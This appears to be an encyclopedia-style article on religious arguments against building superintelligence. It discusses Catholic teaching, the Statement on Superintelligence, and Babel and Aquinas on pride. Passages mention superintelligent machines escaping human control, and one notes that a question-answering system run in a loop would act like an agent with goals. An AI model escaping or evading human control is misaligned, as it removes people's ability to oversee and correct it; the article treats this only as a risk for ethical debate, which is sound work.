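# Religious arguments for never building superintelligence

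## What "never" means, and who can say it for a religion

Religious arguments against superintelligence start from beliefs about God, creation and the human person, and conclude that people should not build machines more intelligent than themselves. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Catholic, evangelical Protestant, Jewish and Muslim thinkers have taken up the question, drawing on the teaching of Genesis that God made human beings in his own image, the biblical ban on idols, Jewish legends of a man made of clay, and the rules Muslim jurists use to forbid what does harm. Some of them think building it would be wrong in itself, and others fear the consequences. Some want humanity to give up the project for good, while others want it delayed, changed or supervised.

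On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV addressed a Vatican meeting on AI. Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that the meeting's co-sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the best-known call to prohibit superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned the same meeting that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines, according to *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

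### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

*Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note by two Vatican departments on artificial and human intelligence, defines the usual terms in paragraphs 8 and 9. "Narrow AI" handles specific, limited tasks, such as translating languages, predicting the path of a storm or classifying images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many researchers hope to build, would be a single system able to work in every cognitive domain and perform any task that human intelligence can. Superintelligence would exceed human intellectual capacities, and some people argue that AGI could one day become superintelligent. In the same paragraph, the departments report that some people fear these possibilities could "eclipse the human person" and others welcome them, but they do not ask for a prohibition there.

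The upper two levels overlap. Paragraph 104 of the note describes AGI as a hypothetical AI that would "match or surpass" human intelligence, which includes part of what paragraph 9 reserves for superintelligence. Campaigners also vary their wording. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The introduction to the institute's statement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has "essentially all cognitive tasks" instead. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a law. A system that beats every human at mathematics, programming and legal research but remains a mediocre teacher and a poor judge of character might well count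 as superintelligent under the press release's definition, but it would not under the statement's.

Both definitions compare performance, and neither requires that the machine understand anything. This matters for Catholic readers in particular, because the Vatican note denies that AI can think at all. The note adds that a future AGI, even one that appeared truly intelligent, "would still remain functional in nature", meaning that it would produce the outputs of intelligence without being a mind. Someone who accepts this can still ask whether people should build superintelligence, since a machine could outdo everyone at every task and have no inner life. The claim that machines cannot really think also doesn't answer the people who want a ban, because they are worried about what the machine could do, or about what its makers would be doing in making it.

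### Permanent renunciation, conditional prohibition and regulation

Three policies are easy to confuse in this debate. A sample sentence for each shows where they part.

- Permanent renunciation is a decision never to build superintelligence, with no condition that would lift it. "Nobody should ever build such a machine, however safe and however popular it might become."
- Conditional prohibition is a ban that ends when stated conditions are met. "Nobody may build such a machine until we know that it is safe and the public has agreed to it."
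- Regulation means rules on how AI is built and used that leave the building of superintelligence lawful. "Companies may build such a machine if they submit to inspection and pay for the harm they cause."

The practical way to tell a conditional prohibition from a permanent renunciation is to ask what new fact would change the speaker's mind. Proof of safety would satisfy many supporters of a conditional prohibition, but it would not persuade someone who supports permanent renunciation.

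The Statement on Superintelligence is the model of a conditional prohibition. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025, and scientists, politicians and some religious leaders signed it. (The institute's press page is now dated 27 March 2026, but O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) both reported the launch on 22 October.) The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" two things have happened: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

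Scientists are to judge whether the first condition is met, and the public is to judge the second. Neither condition mentions God, the soul or human dignity, so a believer who signs for religious reasons endorses a test with no religious content. The text also leaves open how broad a consensus must be, who would certify it, and which governments would enforce the ban in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, reported that the policy writer Dean Ball and others criticised the Statement for this lack of detail. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a public show of agreement gives people a reason to work out the details.

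The words "not lifted before" make consensus and public support necessary for lifting the ban, but they do not require the ban to end once both exist. A person who wants superintelligence never to exist can therefore sign in good conscience, and so can someone who hopes to see it built in ten years. Most readers have nevertheless taken the Statement as a call to wait, and thezvi put "For Now" in his headline.

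Some signatories' comments don't fit either reading neatly. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, in a remark that Hardin published with the Statement, called the creation of superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". "Immoral" and "unnecessary" sound like reasons never to build them, but in the preceding sentence Moore described the machines he opposes as ones "that nobody knows how to control", an objection that solving the control problem would remove. His comment comes nearest to permanent renunciation of the religious comments in the press release, but does not clearly commit to it.

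At the other edge, conditional prohibition is hard to distinguish from regulation, but the Statement falls on the side of prohibition. Russell, who also signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it only proposed to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, since governments forbid the sale of untested medicines and nobody calls this a prohibition of medicine. But a drug regulator judges one product at a time, when its maker applies, and making medicines in general stays lawful. The Statement would forbid all superintelligence until both the world's scientists and the public accept it, and no single company could earn an exemption by good conduct.

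A pause of fixed length is a different position again. In March 2023 the same institute had asked for a six-month halt to AI training, as Semafor recalled, and that halt would have ended on schedule whether or not anyone had learned to build safely. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the institute's polling, about two in three American adults think superintelligence should not be created, "at least until" someone proves it safe and controllable. People who would wait and people who would refuse forever could both agree with that, so the figure does not measure support for "never".

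### How far a religious text commits a religion

A religious statement about AI may bind a billion people in conscience or commit only its author. The table lists the kinds of text that come up most often, with the four Catholic kinds in descending order of authority. The other four can't be ranked against these or each other, because each tradition distributes authority differently.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it asks of believers |
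|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | The pope, in his own name | Catholics owe it serious assent as papal teaching |
| Doctrinal note | A Vatican department, with the pope's approval | Catholics owe it assent too, but an encyclical outranks it |
| Papal speech | The pope, to a particular audience | Its weight grows if he repeats the point elsewhere |
| Papal press remark or social media post | The pope, often informally | It shows his opinion and settles little alone |
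| Denominational resolution | Delegates at a church meeting | It records the view of that meeting; its force depends on the church's constitution |
| Responsum (a written ruling on Jewish law) | A rabbi or a committee of rabbis | It guides those who accept that authority |
| Fatwa (an opinion on Islamic law) | A qualified Muslim scholar or a council | It is non-binding, and a Muslim may follow another scholar |
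| Signature on an open letter | One member of the clergy | It commits the signer |

In Catholicism, the pope and bishops hold the teaching authority, called the magisterium. The Second Vatican Council explained it in *Lumen Gentium* (1964), its constitution on the nature of the Church. Paragraph 25 calls for Catholics to give religious submission of mind and will to the pope's teaching even when he is not making an infallible definition. It also lists three signs of how firmly he means a teaching: the character of the document, how often he repeats the doctrine, and his manner of speaking.

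The weightiest Catholic text about AI on that scale is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Leo XIV. The Vatican's press bulletin of 25 May 2026 on its publication, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), dates the signing to 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on labour and capital. *Antiqua et Nova* ranks lower. Two departments of the Vatican's central administration, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, issued it under the names of their own heads and secretaries. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, and it is dated 28 January. His approval gives the note a share in papal teaching authority, but it was ordinary approval, which leaves a text the work of the department that wrote it. A pope who wants to make such a document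 fully his own approves it "in specific form", and the closing formula of *Antiqua et Nova* does not contain those words.

Even an encyclical has limited authority on technical subjects. 24 Chasa quotes a passage of *Magnifica Humanitas* in which Leo declines to give a definitive opinion on many concrete questions and encourages honest debate among experts. A pope who taught that building superintelligence is wrong in every circumstance would be stating a moral principle, which his office gives him the authority to do. If he urged a ban because he expected the machines to escape control, he would also be relying on a forecast about engineering, and Catholics may disagree with such a forecast without being disloyal.

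Leo's less formal statements need the same care. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes his post on X of 30 October 2026, which described a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". He proposes rejecting applications of AI, and only when necessary, so the sentence fits a ban on particular weapons better than a permanent renunciation of superintelligence. His speech to the Vatican meeting that day carries somewhat more weight, partly because, as Mint noted, he repeated many of the encyclical's main points. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* reports that he told journalists on the papal plane in September that experts' worries about AI were not "fake news". That comment carries little weight. It shows that he takes the danger seriously, but not which of the three policies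 he would choose.

### Traditions without a pope

Judaism, Sunni Islam and evangelical Protestantism have no office that could forbid all their members from building superintelligence, and the reasons differ.

Jewish law once had a supreme court, the Sanhedrin, which ceased to function in late antiquity. Since then rabbis have answered questions one at a time, and an answer spreads only as far as other rabbis and communities accept it. The ban on polygamy that tradition credits to Rabbenu Gershom, a German rabbi of about the year 1000, became law for the Jews of northern and central Europe, but many communities in Spain and the Islamic world never adopted it. No modern institution has authority over all Jews. Israel's Chief Rabbinate controls Jewish marriage in Israel but has no authority over Reform Jews in New York, and the law committee of the American Conservative movement can approve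 two contradictory responsa on the same question. Communities would therefore have to accept a permanent Jewish ban on superintelligence one by one.

Sunni Muslims have no ordained priesthood. Scholars earn authority through learning and reputation, and they work within several schools of law that recognise one another as legitimate. Governments appoint muftis, and international councils such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah issue collective opinions, but a believer in another country may follow a different scholar. The nearest thing to a universal ruling is *ijma*, the consensus of qualified jurists, but a consensus on a new technology could take generations to form, if it formed at all. Twelver Shia Islam is more hierarchical. Lay believers follow a senior living jurist, whose rulings bind them, but there are several such jurists at any time and they can disagree.

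Evangelicals treat the Bible as the final authority, above any church office, and their churches belong to many denominations or to none. Delegates to the annual meeting of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, vote on resolutions about public questions, but each congregation governs itself and may ignore the result. Some evangelical churches, such as the conservative Presbyterian ones, have assemblies with power over their ministers, but only within their own denomination.

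An individual signature is weaker evidence of a religion's position than any of these collective texts, even when the signer advises the religion's leaders. Paolo Benanti, whom Hardin lists as a papal adviser on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence as an individual, and his signature did not make the statement's conditional prohibition Holy See policy.

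## Wrong in itself, or wrong because of what follows

Paolo Benanti, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable" in Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. That sounds like a verdict with no exceptions, but he then concludes that development cannot go ahead "without sufficient oversight", so enough oversight would presumably make it acceptable. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* nevertheless summed up his view as a plain refusal to proceed. Readers can interpret him differently because "morally unacceptable" can mean either wrong in itself or wrong because of what follows.

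An intrinsic objection is to the act of building superintelligence itself, whatever its results, while a consequence-based objection is to building it because of the harms it would or might cause. The philosopher Comstock (2001), in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, made the same distinction in the dispute over modified crops and called objections based on harm "extrinsic".

The harms need not be physical. Simons (2022) notes in *Playing God* that the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel worry less about genetic engineering's effects on health than about its effects on values such as autonomy and humility. Sandel predicts that it will change how people regard their own gifts. This is a claim about results, so his objection is consequence-based. It would be intrinsic if he held that engineering a child is arrogant even when nobody's attitudes change.

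### Object, intention and circumstances

Catholic theologians have a detailed account of how an act can be wrong in itself. John Paul II (1993) restated it in the encyclical *Veritatis splendor*, against theologians who judged acts by weighing their good and bad effects. On this account, the object of an act is what the person chooses to do, the intention is their further purpose, and the circumstances include the consequences they can foresee. The pope borrows an example from Thomas Aquinas, in which someone robs to feed the poor. The object is robbery, the intention is charity, and the amount stolen is a circumstance. The charitable intention does not excuse the robbery. He adds in paragraph 77 that good consequences can make an evil act less grave but cannot change what kind of act it is.

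In paragraph 80 of the encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*, Pope John Paul II calls acts "intrinsically evil" if their object is so opposed to the good of the human person that no purpose or situation could justify them. As examples, he repeats a list from the Second Vatican Council that includes genocide, torture, slavery and deportation. Rules against such acts have no exceptions, whereas a duty to do good, such as helping the poor, leaves room for judgement about when and how. The legal philosopher Finnis (2015) takes exceptionless norms to be the encyclical's central teaching.

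If building superintelligence belonged on that list, people would have to renounce it permanently, and the hope of curing cancer would no more justify it than giving to charity justifies the robber's theft. But few Catholics think a state does wrong every time it deports a foreign criminal, so "deportation" on the list has to mean something narrower. "Building superintelligence" would also need a narrower definition before a rule against it could bind without exception.

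### What the builders would be choosing

In paragraph 78 John Paul defines the object as "the proximate end of a deliberate decision", meaning what a person immediately sets out to do, seen from that person's own point of view. He denies that it is a merely physical event, so "running a program on a hundred thousand chips" does not specify an object, any more than "moving one's hand" does. Crisis Magazine's *Locating Right and Wrong* defends him on this point against critics who think the Church judges some acts, sexual ones above all, by their physical description alone.

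The trouble is that "superintelligence" names a level of ability, and a person could set out to build a machine that reaches it while doing several morally different things. An engineer might be making a very capable tool, and Catholics have no objection to tools as such. A company might be making a replacement for human workers, or even for human beings, which looks worse if replacement is the plan and less bad if it is a side effect of selling software. Benanti warns that people may erect "a new, lifeless authority", but he calls this danger "inadvertent", and nobody inadvertently chooses the object of an act. A cult might build a machine in order to worship it. That would be idolatry, which John Paul treats as grave sin, though few engineers would recognise it as their aim. (The charge of pride, which preachers often illustrate with the tower of Babel, raises a similar question about what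 the builders are really after.)

Builders cannot pick the most flattering description of their act. A robber does not change his act by calling it redistribution, and a developer who needs his machine to make human judgement unnecessary cannot say that he was only writing code. But Catholic moralists disagree about how closely an effect must be tied to a choice before it becomes part of the act's moral object, and most of the effects people fear from superintelligence are not closely tied to the choice to build it.

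A Catholic who proposes an intrinsic prohibition also has to say what good it protects. *Dignitas personae* (2008), a Vatican instruction on bioethics, teaches that people share in God's creative power through technical work, and that every legitimate prohibition must "protect an authentic moral good". That good need not belong to an identifiable victim. John Paul's examples include contraception, which the Church condemns even when both spouses want it. An opponent of superintelligence therefore must name the good that building it contradicts, but doesn't have to show that the act itself injures anyone. The *Compact* essayist thinks the Vatican has reason to move slowly here, because the concept is contested and later developments could contradict a hasty statement.

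### The safe case and the overreach test

One test for sorting the arguments, the safe case, is to imagine a superintelligence that is controllable, beneficial, fairly shared and publicly accepted, and ask whether the objection still applies. An objection that no longer applies was based on consequences, while one that still applies either holds that building superintelligence is wrong in itself or depends on some harm that the test left out.

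Some critics will reply that the safe case could never happen. They may be right, but their objection then rests on a prediction about consequences, which is what the test was meant to reveal. Others will say that "beneficial" begs the question, because a machine that did everything for people would harm them. The fair response is to assume that the machine brings only ordinary benefits, such as health, wealth and free time, and let the critic explain what would still be wrong.

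The overreach test asks whether an argument would also condemn technologies that its own tradition accepts. Comstock applied it to the complaint that genetic engineers turn life into a commodity, noting that farmers have long sold wheat and pigs. He similarly told people who feared that biotechnology would bring historically unprecedented power that the change from hunting to farming had done so too, and that writing, government and philosophy had come with it. Anyone who accepts farming therefore needs a better reason to reject genetically engineered crops.

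A person can still defend an argument that fails this test by finding a relevant difference between the old technology and the new one, or by accepting the wider condemnation. Comstock concedes that some religious traditions might say they never approved of treating life as a commodity and now see a chance to reverse course. The test shows how much else a person has to give up to keep the argument.

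### Playing God with genes

"Playing God" is the best-known religious objection to new technology, but people mean many things by it. Eubios Ethics Institute's *Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century* lists meanings ranging from tinkering with nature to deciding other people's fate without authority. A contributor to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argued that the secular version reduces to other objections, such as unforeseen consequences. If superintelligence were safe, there would be no harmful surprises, so that version would lose its force. The environmental writer Bill McKibben objects instead to "the simple act of creating new forms of life", in a passage reproduced on a Canadian government page, *On Playing God*. His objection would stand even if every new organism were harmless.

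Comstock answers the intrinsic version by arguing that believers disagree about what God has reserved for himself. He writes as a practising evangelical whose church holds that God endorses invention, and he cites Jewish mystical writings in which God expects people to help improve the world. He also mentions that Orthodox rabbis had accepted cheese made with a genetically modified enzyme, which was then used in seventy per cent of American cheese. These examples show that not all believers share the objection, but they don't show that God reserves nothing. Kirkham observes in *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'* that philosophers tend to dismiss such objections quickly, while the objections continue to trouble the public.

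*Germ-line genetic engineering*, by the Catholic bioethicist Jones, asks more carefully whether his Church's teaching on changing genes that descendants will inherit amounts to "not yet" or "never". Jones found that Vatican documents on genetics never accuse anyone of playing God. *Dignitas personae* condemns germ-line therapy "in its current state" because of the risk to offspring and because treating embryos involves IVF, which the Church rejects on other grounds. Neither reason would apply if doctors could do it safely and without IVF. The International Theological Commission, a Vatican advisory body whose opinions do not bind Catholics, accepts such therapy in principle and suggests altering the cells that produce sperm.

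Other passages are stricter. *Donum vitae*, a 1987 Vatican instruction, says that benefits to future humanity can in no way justify attempts to produce people with chosen qualities. Jones notes that this might cover all germ-line engineering or only the non-medical kind. The summary in the Nathaniel Centre's *Dignitas Personae*, from New Zealand, gives two kinds of objection to enhancement. The first concerns a consequence, that people who lack the favoured qualities may suffer stigma. The second is that some human beings would exercise "unjust domination" over others, which might be wrong even if everyone were pleased with the result.

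Jones then argues that one objection to germ-line engineering remains even if the procedure is safe. A doctor treats a patient, but someone who edits sperm or eggs before conception has no patient, because the child does not yet exist. That person is instead deciding what sort of people there will be. Jones contrasts this with building a park for future generations "whoever they may be", which benefits people without selecting them. For this reason he calls germ-line engineering playing God, and he places the wrong in the intention it embodies. In John Paul's terms, this intention is closer to the object of the act than to a further motive, because choosing the qualities of future people is the immediate aim.

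Jones's contrast between patients and possible people passes the overreach test in most cases, because it does not condemn ordinary medicine or public works. It works less well for an embryo that already exists. Catholic teaching gives the embryo the respect owed to a person, so the embryo counts as a patient, and Jones himself allows that a treatment may alter a patient's descendants as a side effect. Even so, he does what an intrinsic objection to superintelligence would have to do, by identifying something that these engineers choose and doctors do not.

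### Why "intrinsic" does not mean "permanent"

Comstock assumed that the two distinctions match. He argued that consequence-based objections cannot justify even a moratorium, because the harms may turn out to be small and only research can show whether they are. A sound intrinsic objection, in his view, would justify a permanent ban. Four familiar cases show that both claims are too simple.

| | A change could lift the ban | No realistic change would lift it |
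|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic objection | Germ-line therapy that destroys embryos, for a Catholic: a method that spares them would remove this objection | Torture |
| Consequence-based objection | An untested drug: successful trials would remove the objection | Lead in petrol: lead will always be poisonous |

Nobody thinks that adding lead to petrol is wicked in itself, yet no one expects governments to bring it back. A ban that rests on harm can last for ever if the harm depends on a fact that won't change. In the opposite corner, a wrong that admits no exceptions may attach to one way of making something, so that a different method frees the technology. (Muslim jurists make a related distinction, between what is forbidden in itself and what is forbidden for another reason.)

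Comstock's appeal to research also suits crops better than superintelligence. A scientist can grow modified maize in a fenced field and destroy it if something goes wrong. A laboratory could not safely give a superintelligence the chance to escape control to find out whether it would. When a test might itself cause the disaster, not knowing the result is a reason not to run it.

### If people never stop sinning

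The most serious religious attempt to argue from harm that superintelligence should never be built starts from the Christian doctrine of the fall, which holds that human beings are inclined to do wrong and cannot cure themselves. *Dignitas personae* states that people have abused, and can continue to abuse, the powers God gave them, and mentions war and the oppression of the weak. Jones complains that optimistic theologians of technology read the first two chapters of Genesis, on creation, and skip the third, on the fall. The argument runs as follows.

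1. Human beings will remain sinful for as long as history lasts.
2. Superintelligence would give the people who control it enormous power over everyone else.
3. Sinful people who hold enormous power will sooner or later abuse it.
4. Abuse of this power could do catastrophic harm that nobody could undo.
5. People should not build something if they cannot prevent its catastrophic abuse.
6. Therefore people should not build superintelligence at any time in history.

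The argument is consequence-based, because in the safe case nobody abuses the machine and the fourth premise does not apply. But its defender will say that the safe case assumes people without sin. Even if engineers one day prove that a machine obeys its owners, the proof will not make the owners good.

The prohibition must rest on the second and fourth premises, the scale of the power and the fact that nobody could repair the damage. If the first and third were enough, believers would also have to give up medicine, because doctors are sinners and some have carried out compulsory sterilisations and lethal experiments. Yet the Vatican responds to the risks of stem-cell treatment, where the cells come from a legitimate source, by asking for scientific rigour, prudence and as little danger to patients as possible.

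Nuclear power is a harder comparison, since reactor accidents can poison whole regions and the same enrichment plants can serve weapons programmes. When Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, he recalled the Church's long support for nuclear disarmament, according to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026). But the Holy See was also a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects for its misuse. Pope Francis was warier, telling reporters in 2019 that he personally would not use nuclear power until it was completely safe. Reactors run by sinful people will never be completely safe, so if Francis's standard became law, the argument from sin would shut every reactor for good. A Catholic who accepts reactors under inspection but would never allow superintelligence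 must hold that superintelligence would be much more dangerous, or much harder to inspect. That may well be true, but it is a technical and political judgement that does not follow from the doctrine of sin. John Paul doubted, in paragraph 77, that calculations of consequences could justify an absolute obligation, because nobody can calculate all the consequences.

Someone who accepts the doctrine can also reply that people need courts, inspectors and divided powers because they are sinful, and that these work tolerably well even though sinners run them. The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr defended democracy on this ground in 1944. *Dignitas personae* counts the legal prohibition of slavery as progress, which it could hardly be if fallen people were unable to restrain one another.

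Defenders of the argument can answer that restraint depends on a rough balance of power. A court can discipline a company because the company cannot outwit or overpower the state, but the owner of a superintelligence might be able to do both. This is a good answer, but a permanent ban faces a similar difficulty, because sinful governments would have to enforce it against rivals who would gain a great deal by cheating. It is probably easier to verify that nobody has built a superintelligence than that somebody is using one well, so a ban may be more feasible than safe use. Still, someone who thinks no institution could keep control of superintelligence has to explain how institutions could keep it from being built. The argument strongly supports a long ban with strict conditions for lifting it. It supports a permanent ban only if no future institution could keep control of superintelligence,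 and people who believe in sin can reasonably disagree about that.

### An answering machine and an accident

Suppose a company builds a system that only answers questions, but does so better than any human expert. It has no goals and takes no action between questions. It could still count as superintelligence, because the definition concerns cognitive performance. People who object to making a will that rivals ours, or a creature that might rule over us, would have no objection to this system, but those who think it wrong to make anything that surpasses the human mind still would. Benanti asks that AI remain a tool and never become a master, and with proper oversight this system would seem to meet that condition.

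The argument from sin still applies to a machine that only answers questions, since a murderer could ask it for a poison and a dictator could ask how to find his opponents. A programmer could also write a short loop that asks the machine what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again, and the result would behave much like a machine with goals. Someone who objects to machines with goals would therefore have to oppose adding the loop and, because adding it is easy, might want to forbid the question-answering machine as a precaution.

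Engineers might train a model to write software and unexpectedly find that it outperforms everyone at everything. On John Paul's account, the object of an act is something a person deliberately chooses, so even if building superintelligence were intrinsically evil, these engineers did not choose it. They may still be to blame for recklessness, particularly if colleagues had warned them. But recklessness is a fault in how they handled a risk, and a consequence-based objection describes it better. The intrinsic objection would apply to them only if they then deliberately built another superintelligence.

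The difference would matter to anyone who later wanted to use the machine. The Vatican's *Dignitas personae* tells researchers to refuse biological material that others obtained by destroying embryos, even if the researchers had no part in the destruction. But it allows parents to accept a vaccine made from such cells if their children's health is in danger and they make their disagreement known. If deliberately building a superintelligence were a comparable wrong, a Catholic hospital would need a similarly grave reason to use one. A hospital that wanted to use one built by accident would have no such wrong to distance itself from, and its ethics committee would have to decide based on the risks.

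## Pride and idolatry

In the nine verses of Genesis about the tower of Babel, people who all speak one language settle in the plain of Shinar, learn to bake bricks, and start building a city and a tower with its top in the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and are afraid of being scattered over the earth. God comes down, confuses their speech and scatters them anyway. Tech Policy Press' *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* introduces the story as the oldest we have about technology. A religious opponent of superintelligence can argue from it in five steps.

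1. God stopped the tower because its builders were doing wrong.
2. What they did wrong was to act from pride, seeking by their own power and for their own glory a greatness that belongs to God.
3. Anyone who acts from the same pride does wrong, whatever they are building.
4. People who build superintelligence act from the same pride.
5. Therefore people who build superintelligence do wrong.

An objection to the builders' pride supports never building superintelligence only if nobody could build it without that pride. If the objection applies only to the people who run today's laboratories, it follows that those people should stop or change their reasons.

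### What the builders did wrong

Readers infer pride in the Babel story from the builders' wish to make a name for themselves, though the narrator of Genesis never mentions it. In the next chapter God promises to make Abram's name great, so a great name can't be the problem in itself. Some interpreters think the builders sinned by staying in one place, since God had told Noah's family to fill the earth. Josephus, the first-century Jewish historian, thought they wanted a tower too high for another flood to reach.

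God's words in Genesis 11:6 may be more useful to an opponent of superintelligence than the builders' boast, because they are about capability. He says that this is only the beginning, and that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them. On this reading, God set a limit on what a united humanity may be able to do, and a machine that could do almost anything would break it. But the reading condemns too much, because it would also condemn the eradication of smallpox. The disease had killed people for thousands of years before an international campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported wiped it out. Christians and Jews do not regard that campaign as a repeat of Babel.

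In *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a rabbinic retelling of biblical stories from about the eighth century, the builders of the Tower of Babel ignore a worker who falls to his death, but weep when a brick falls and ask when another will come up in its place. In *Genesis Rabbah*, an older collection, they plan to set an idol on top of the tower with a sword in its hand, as if to make war on God. The same collection explains that God drowned the generation of the Flood but only scattered the builders because they at least loved one another, which is hard to reconcile with the story of the brick. In the nineteenth century, Naftali Zvi Yehuda Berlin, head of the Talmudic academy at Volozhin, suggested that the builders wanted everyone to hold one opinion and would not let dissenters leave.

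These readers all condemn the builders for what they valued, whom they defied or how they treated each other, not for building a tower. Other people could have built the same tower without any of those faults.

### Nehemiah's wall

Leo XIV reads the story in much the same way. He opens his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together, according to a 2026 Today's Catholic news report, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraphs 7 to 10 he contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem under Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court in the fifth century BC, and he returns to both stories in paragraphs 16 and 129.

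Nehemiah got the king's permission to repair Jerusalem's broken walls. Nehemiah 3 lists the people who did the work, including priests, goldsmiths, perfumers and one man with his daughters. Many of them repaired the stretch opposite their own houses. Both of Leo's examples are large building projects, so he cannot be contrasting building with not building. He says himself that the choice is not between a "yes" and a "no" to technology.

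He condemns "Babel syndrome", by which he means the idolatry of profit at the expense of the weak and the pretence that data and performance can express everything, even the mystery of the person. He asks for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes slower adoption of AI, and he denies that this means opposing progress. Applied to superintelligence, his position is an objection to how it is built and occasionally a call to wait, rather than a case for never building it.

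Opponents can find more support in a passage where Leo denies that AI is morally neutral. He wants people to consider whether they use a system for good, but also to examine its design and the view of the person its makers have built into it. So a system could be a Babel by design even if every use of it were benign. A Catholic who thinks superintelligence is such a system would still have to identify the feature that makes it one.

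Critics have attacked the pairing of Babel and Nehemiah for several reasons. Chopra-McGowan (2026), in *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I*, argues that the contrast is too neat for the biblical traditions. In her view, Nehemiah is an awkward hero because his idea of order depended on exclusion and centralised authority. In the last chapter of his book, he reports cursing Jews who had married foreign women, beating some of them and pulling out their hair. The Remnant's *Leo XIV’s AI Encyclical Turns Synodality Into a New Tower of Babel* argues from a traditionalist Catholic position that Leo has turned the Babel story into a defence of pluralism. In *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one participant found the contrast obvious, was surprised that another did not, and wondered whether Jewish and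 Christian habits of reading explained the difference.

Chopra-McGowan, who teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, thinks that Babel may warn less against pride than against the fantasy of concentrating human power in a single system. This reading fits superintelligence better than the usual sermon on pride does. Her worry applies even to some safe superintelligences, because a machine that everyone shared and consulted would still be a single system. But someone could meet it by building several independent machines under different owners, so her reading counts only against concentrating superintelligence in one system.

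### Pride and curiosity in Aquinas

An argument from pride can rest on Thomas Aquinas's general account of pride instead of Genesis 11. In *Pride*, a question of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas describes pride as a disordered desire for one's own excellence. A proud man's will reaches beyond what he is, whereas right reason requires it to aim at what is proportionate to him.

Aquinas thinks it can be virtuous to pursue great things. Magnanimity drives the mind towards them, humility restrains it from wanting them in a disordered way, and pride violates both. He also accepts that people naturally desire to be like God, in whose image they are made, but thinks this desire goes wrong when it exceeds reason. He quotes Augustine on the result, which is that the proud hate being equal with others under God and want to dominate them in God's place.

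Following Pope Gregory the Great, Aquinas lists four kinds of pride. People may treat their gifts as their own work, or as a reward they have earned. They may claim gifts they lack, or look down on others and want to seem the only ones who have what they have. An AI founder who boasts of abilities his system does not have is proud in Gregory's sense, and a company that wants to be the sole owner of superintelligence may well be. But these are attitudes, and a rival could build the same machine without them. Aquinas also denies that all sin comes from pride, since people sometimes do wrong from ignorance or from weakness, like an engineer who helps build something terrible because he is afraid of losing his job.

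Making a machine cleverer than oneself may not express a desire for one's *own* excellence. A programmer who loses at chess to his own program for the first time may feel humbled. A critic can answer that the programmer will take credit for the program, and that he may forget that God gave him the intelligence to write it.

At the start of *Humility*, Aquinas places both pride and curiosity under the virtue of modesty, pride as the opposite of humility and curiosity as the opposite of studiousness. In New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity*, he holds that knowing the truth is good in itself, though people can misuse what they know or grow vain about it. He adds that the desire to know can be disordered in four ways.

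| How the desire goes wrong | What Aquinas has in mind | A possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A less useful study takes someone away from a duty | Priests who leave the gospels for stage plays | A government that pays for superintelligence and neglects its hospitals |
| Someone learns from a forbidden teacher | People who ask demons about the future | A user who consults the machine as an oracle |
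| Someone studies creatures without referring the knowledge to God | "Empty and perishable curiosity", in Augustine's phrase | A laboratory that treats the understanding of intelligence as the highest good |
| Someone studies what is above his capacity | People who ignore the warning in the book of Sirach against searching into things too high for them | Engineers who train systems that they do not understand |

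The warning about capacity applies most directly, because developers cannot fully explain how their largest models work. But Aquinas gives this warning because people who study what is beyond their capacity easily fall into error. If engineers learned to understand the systems and check the results, that reason would no longer apply, so the warning supports delaying superintelligence rather than never building it. *Studiositas and Curiositas* (Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz, 2022) applies the same pair of terms to academic research, which people can plainly do well or badly.

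Sirach also offers uncertain support for a permanent limit. The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* quotes a later chapter of the book, in which God gives people skill so that they may glorify him by using it. The note ends by calling technological progress part of God's plan for creation.

### Whether anyone could build it humbly

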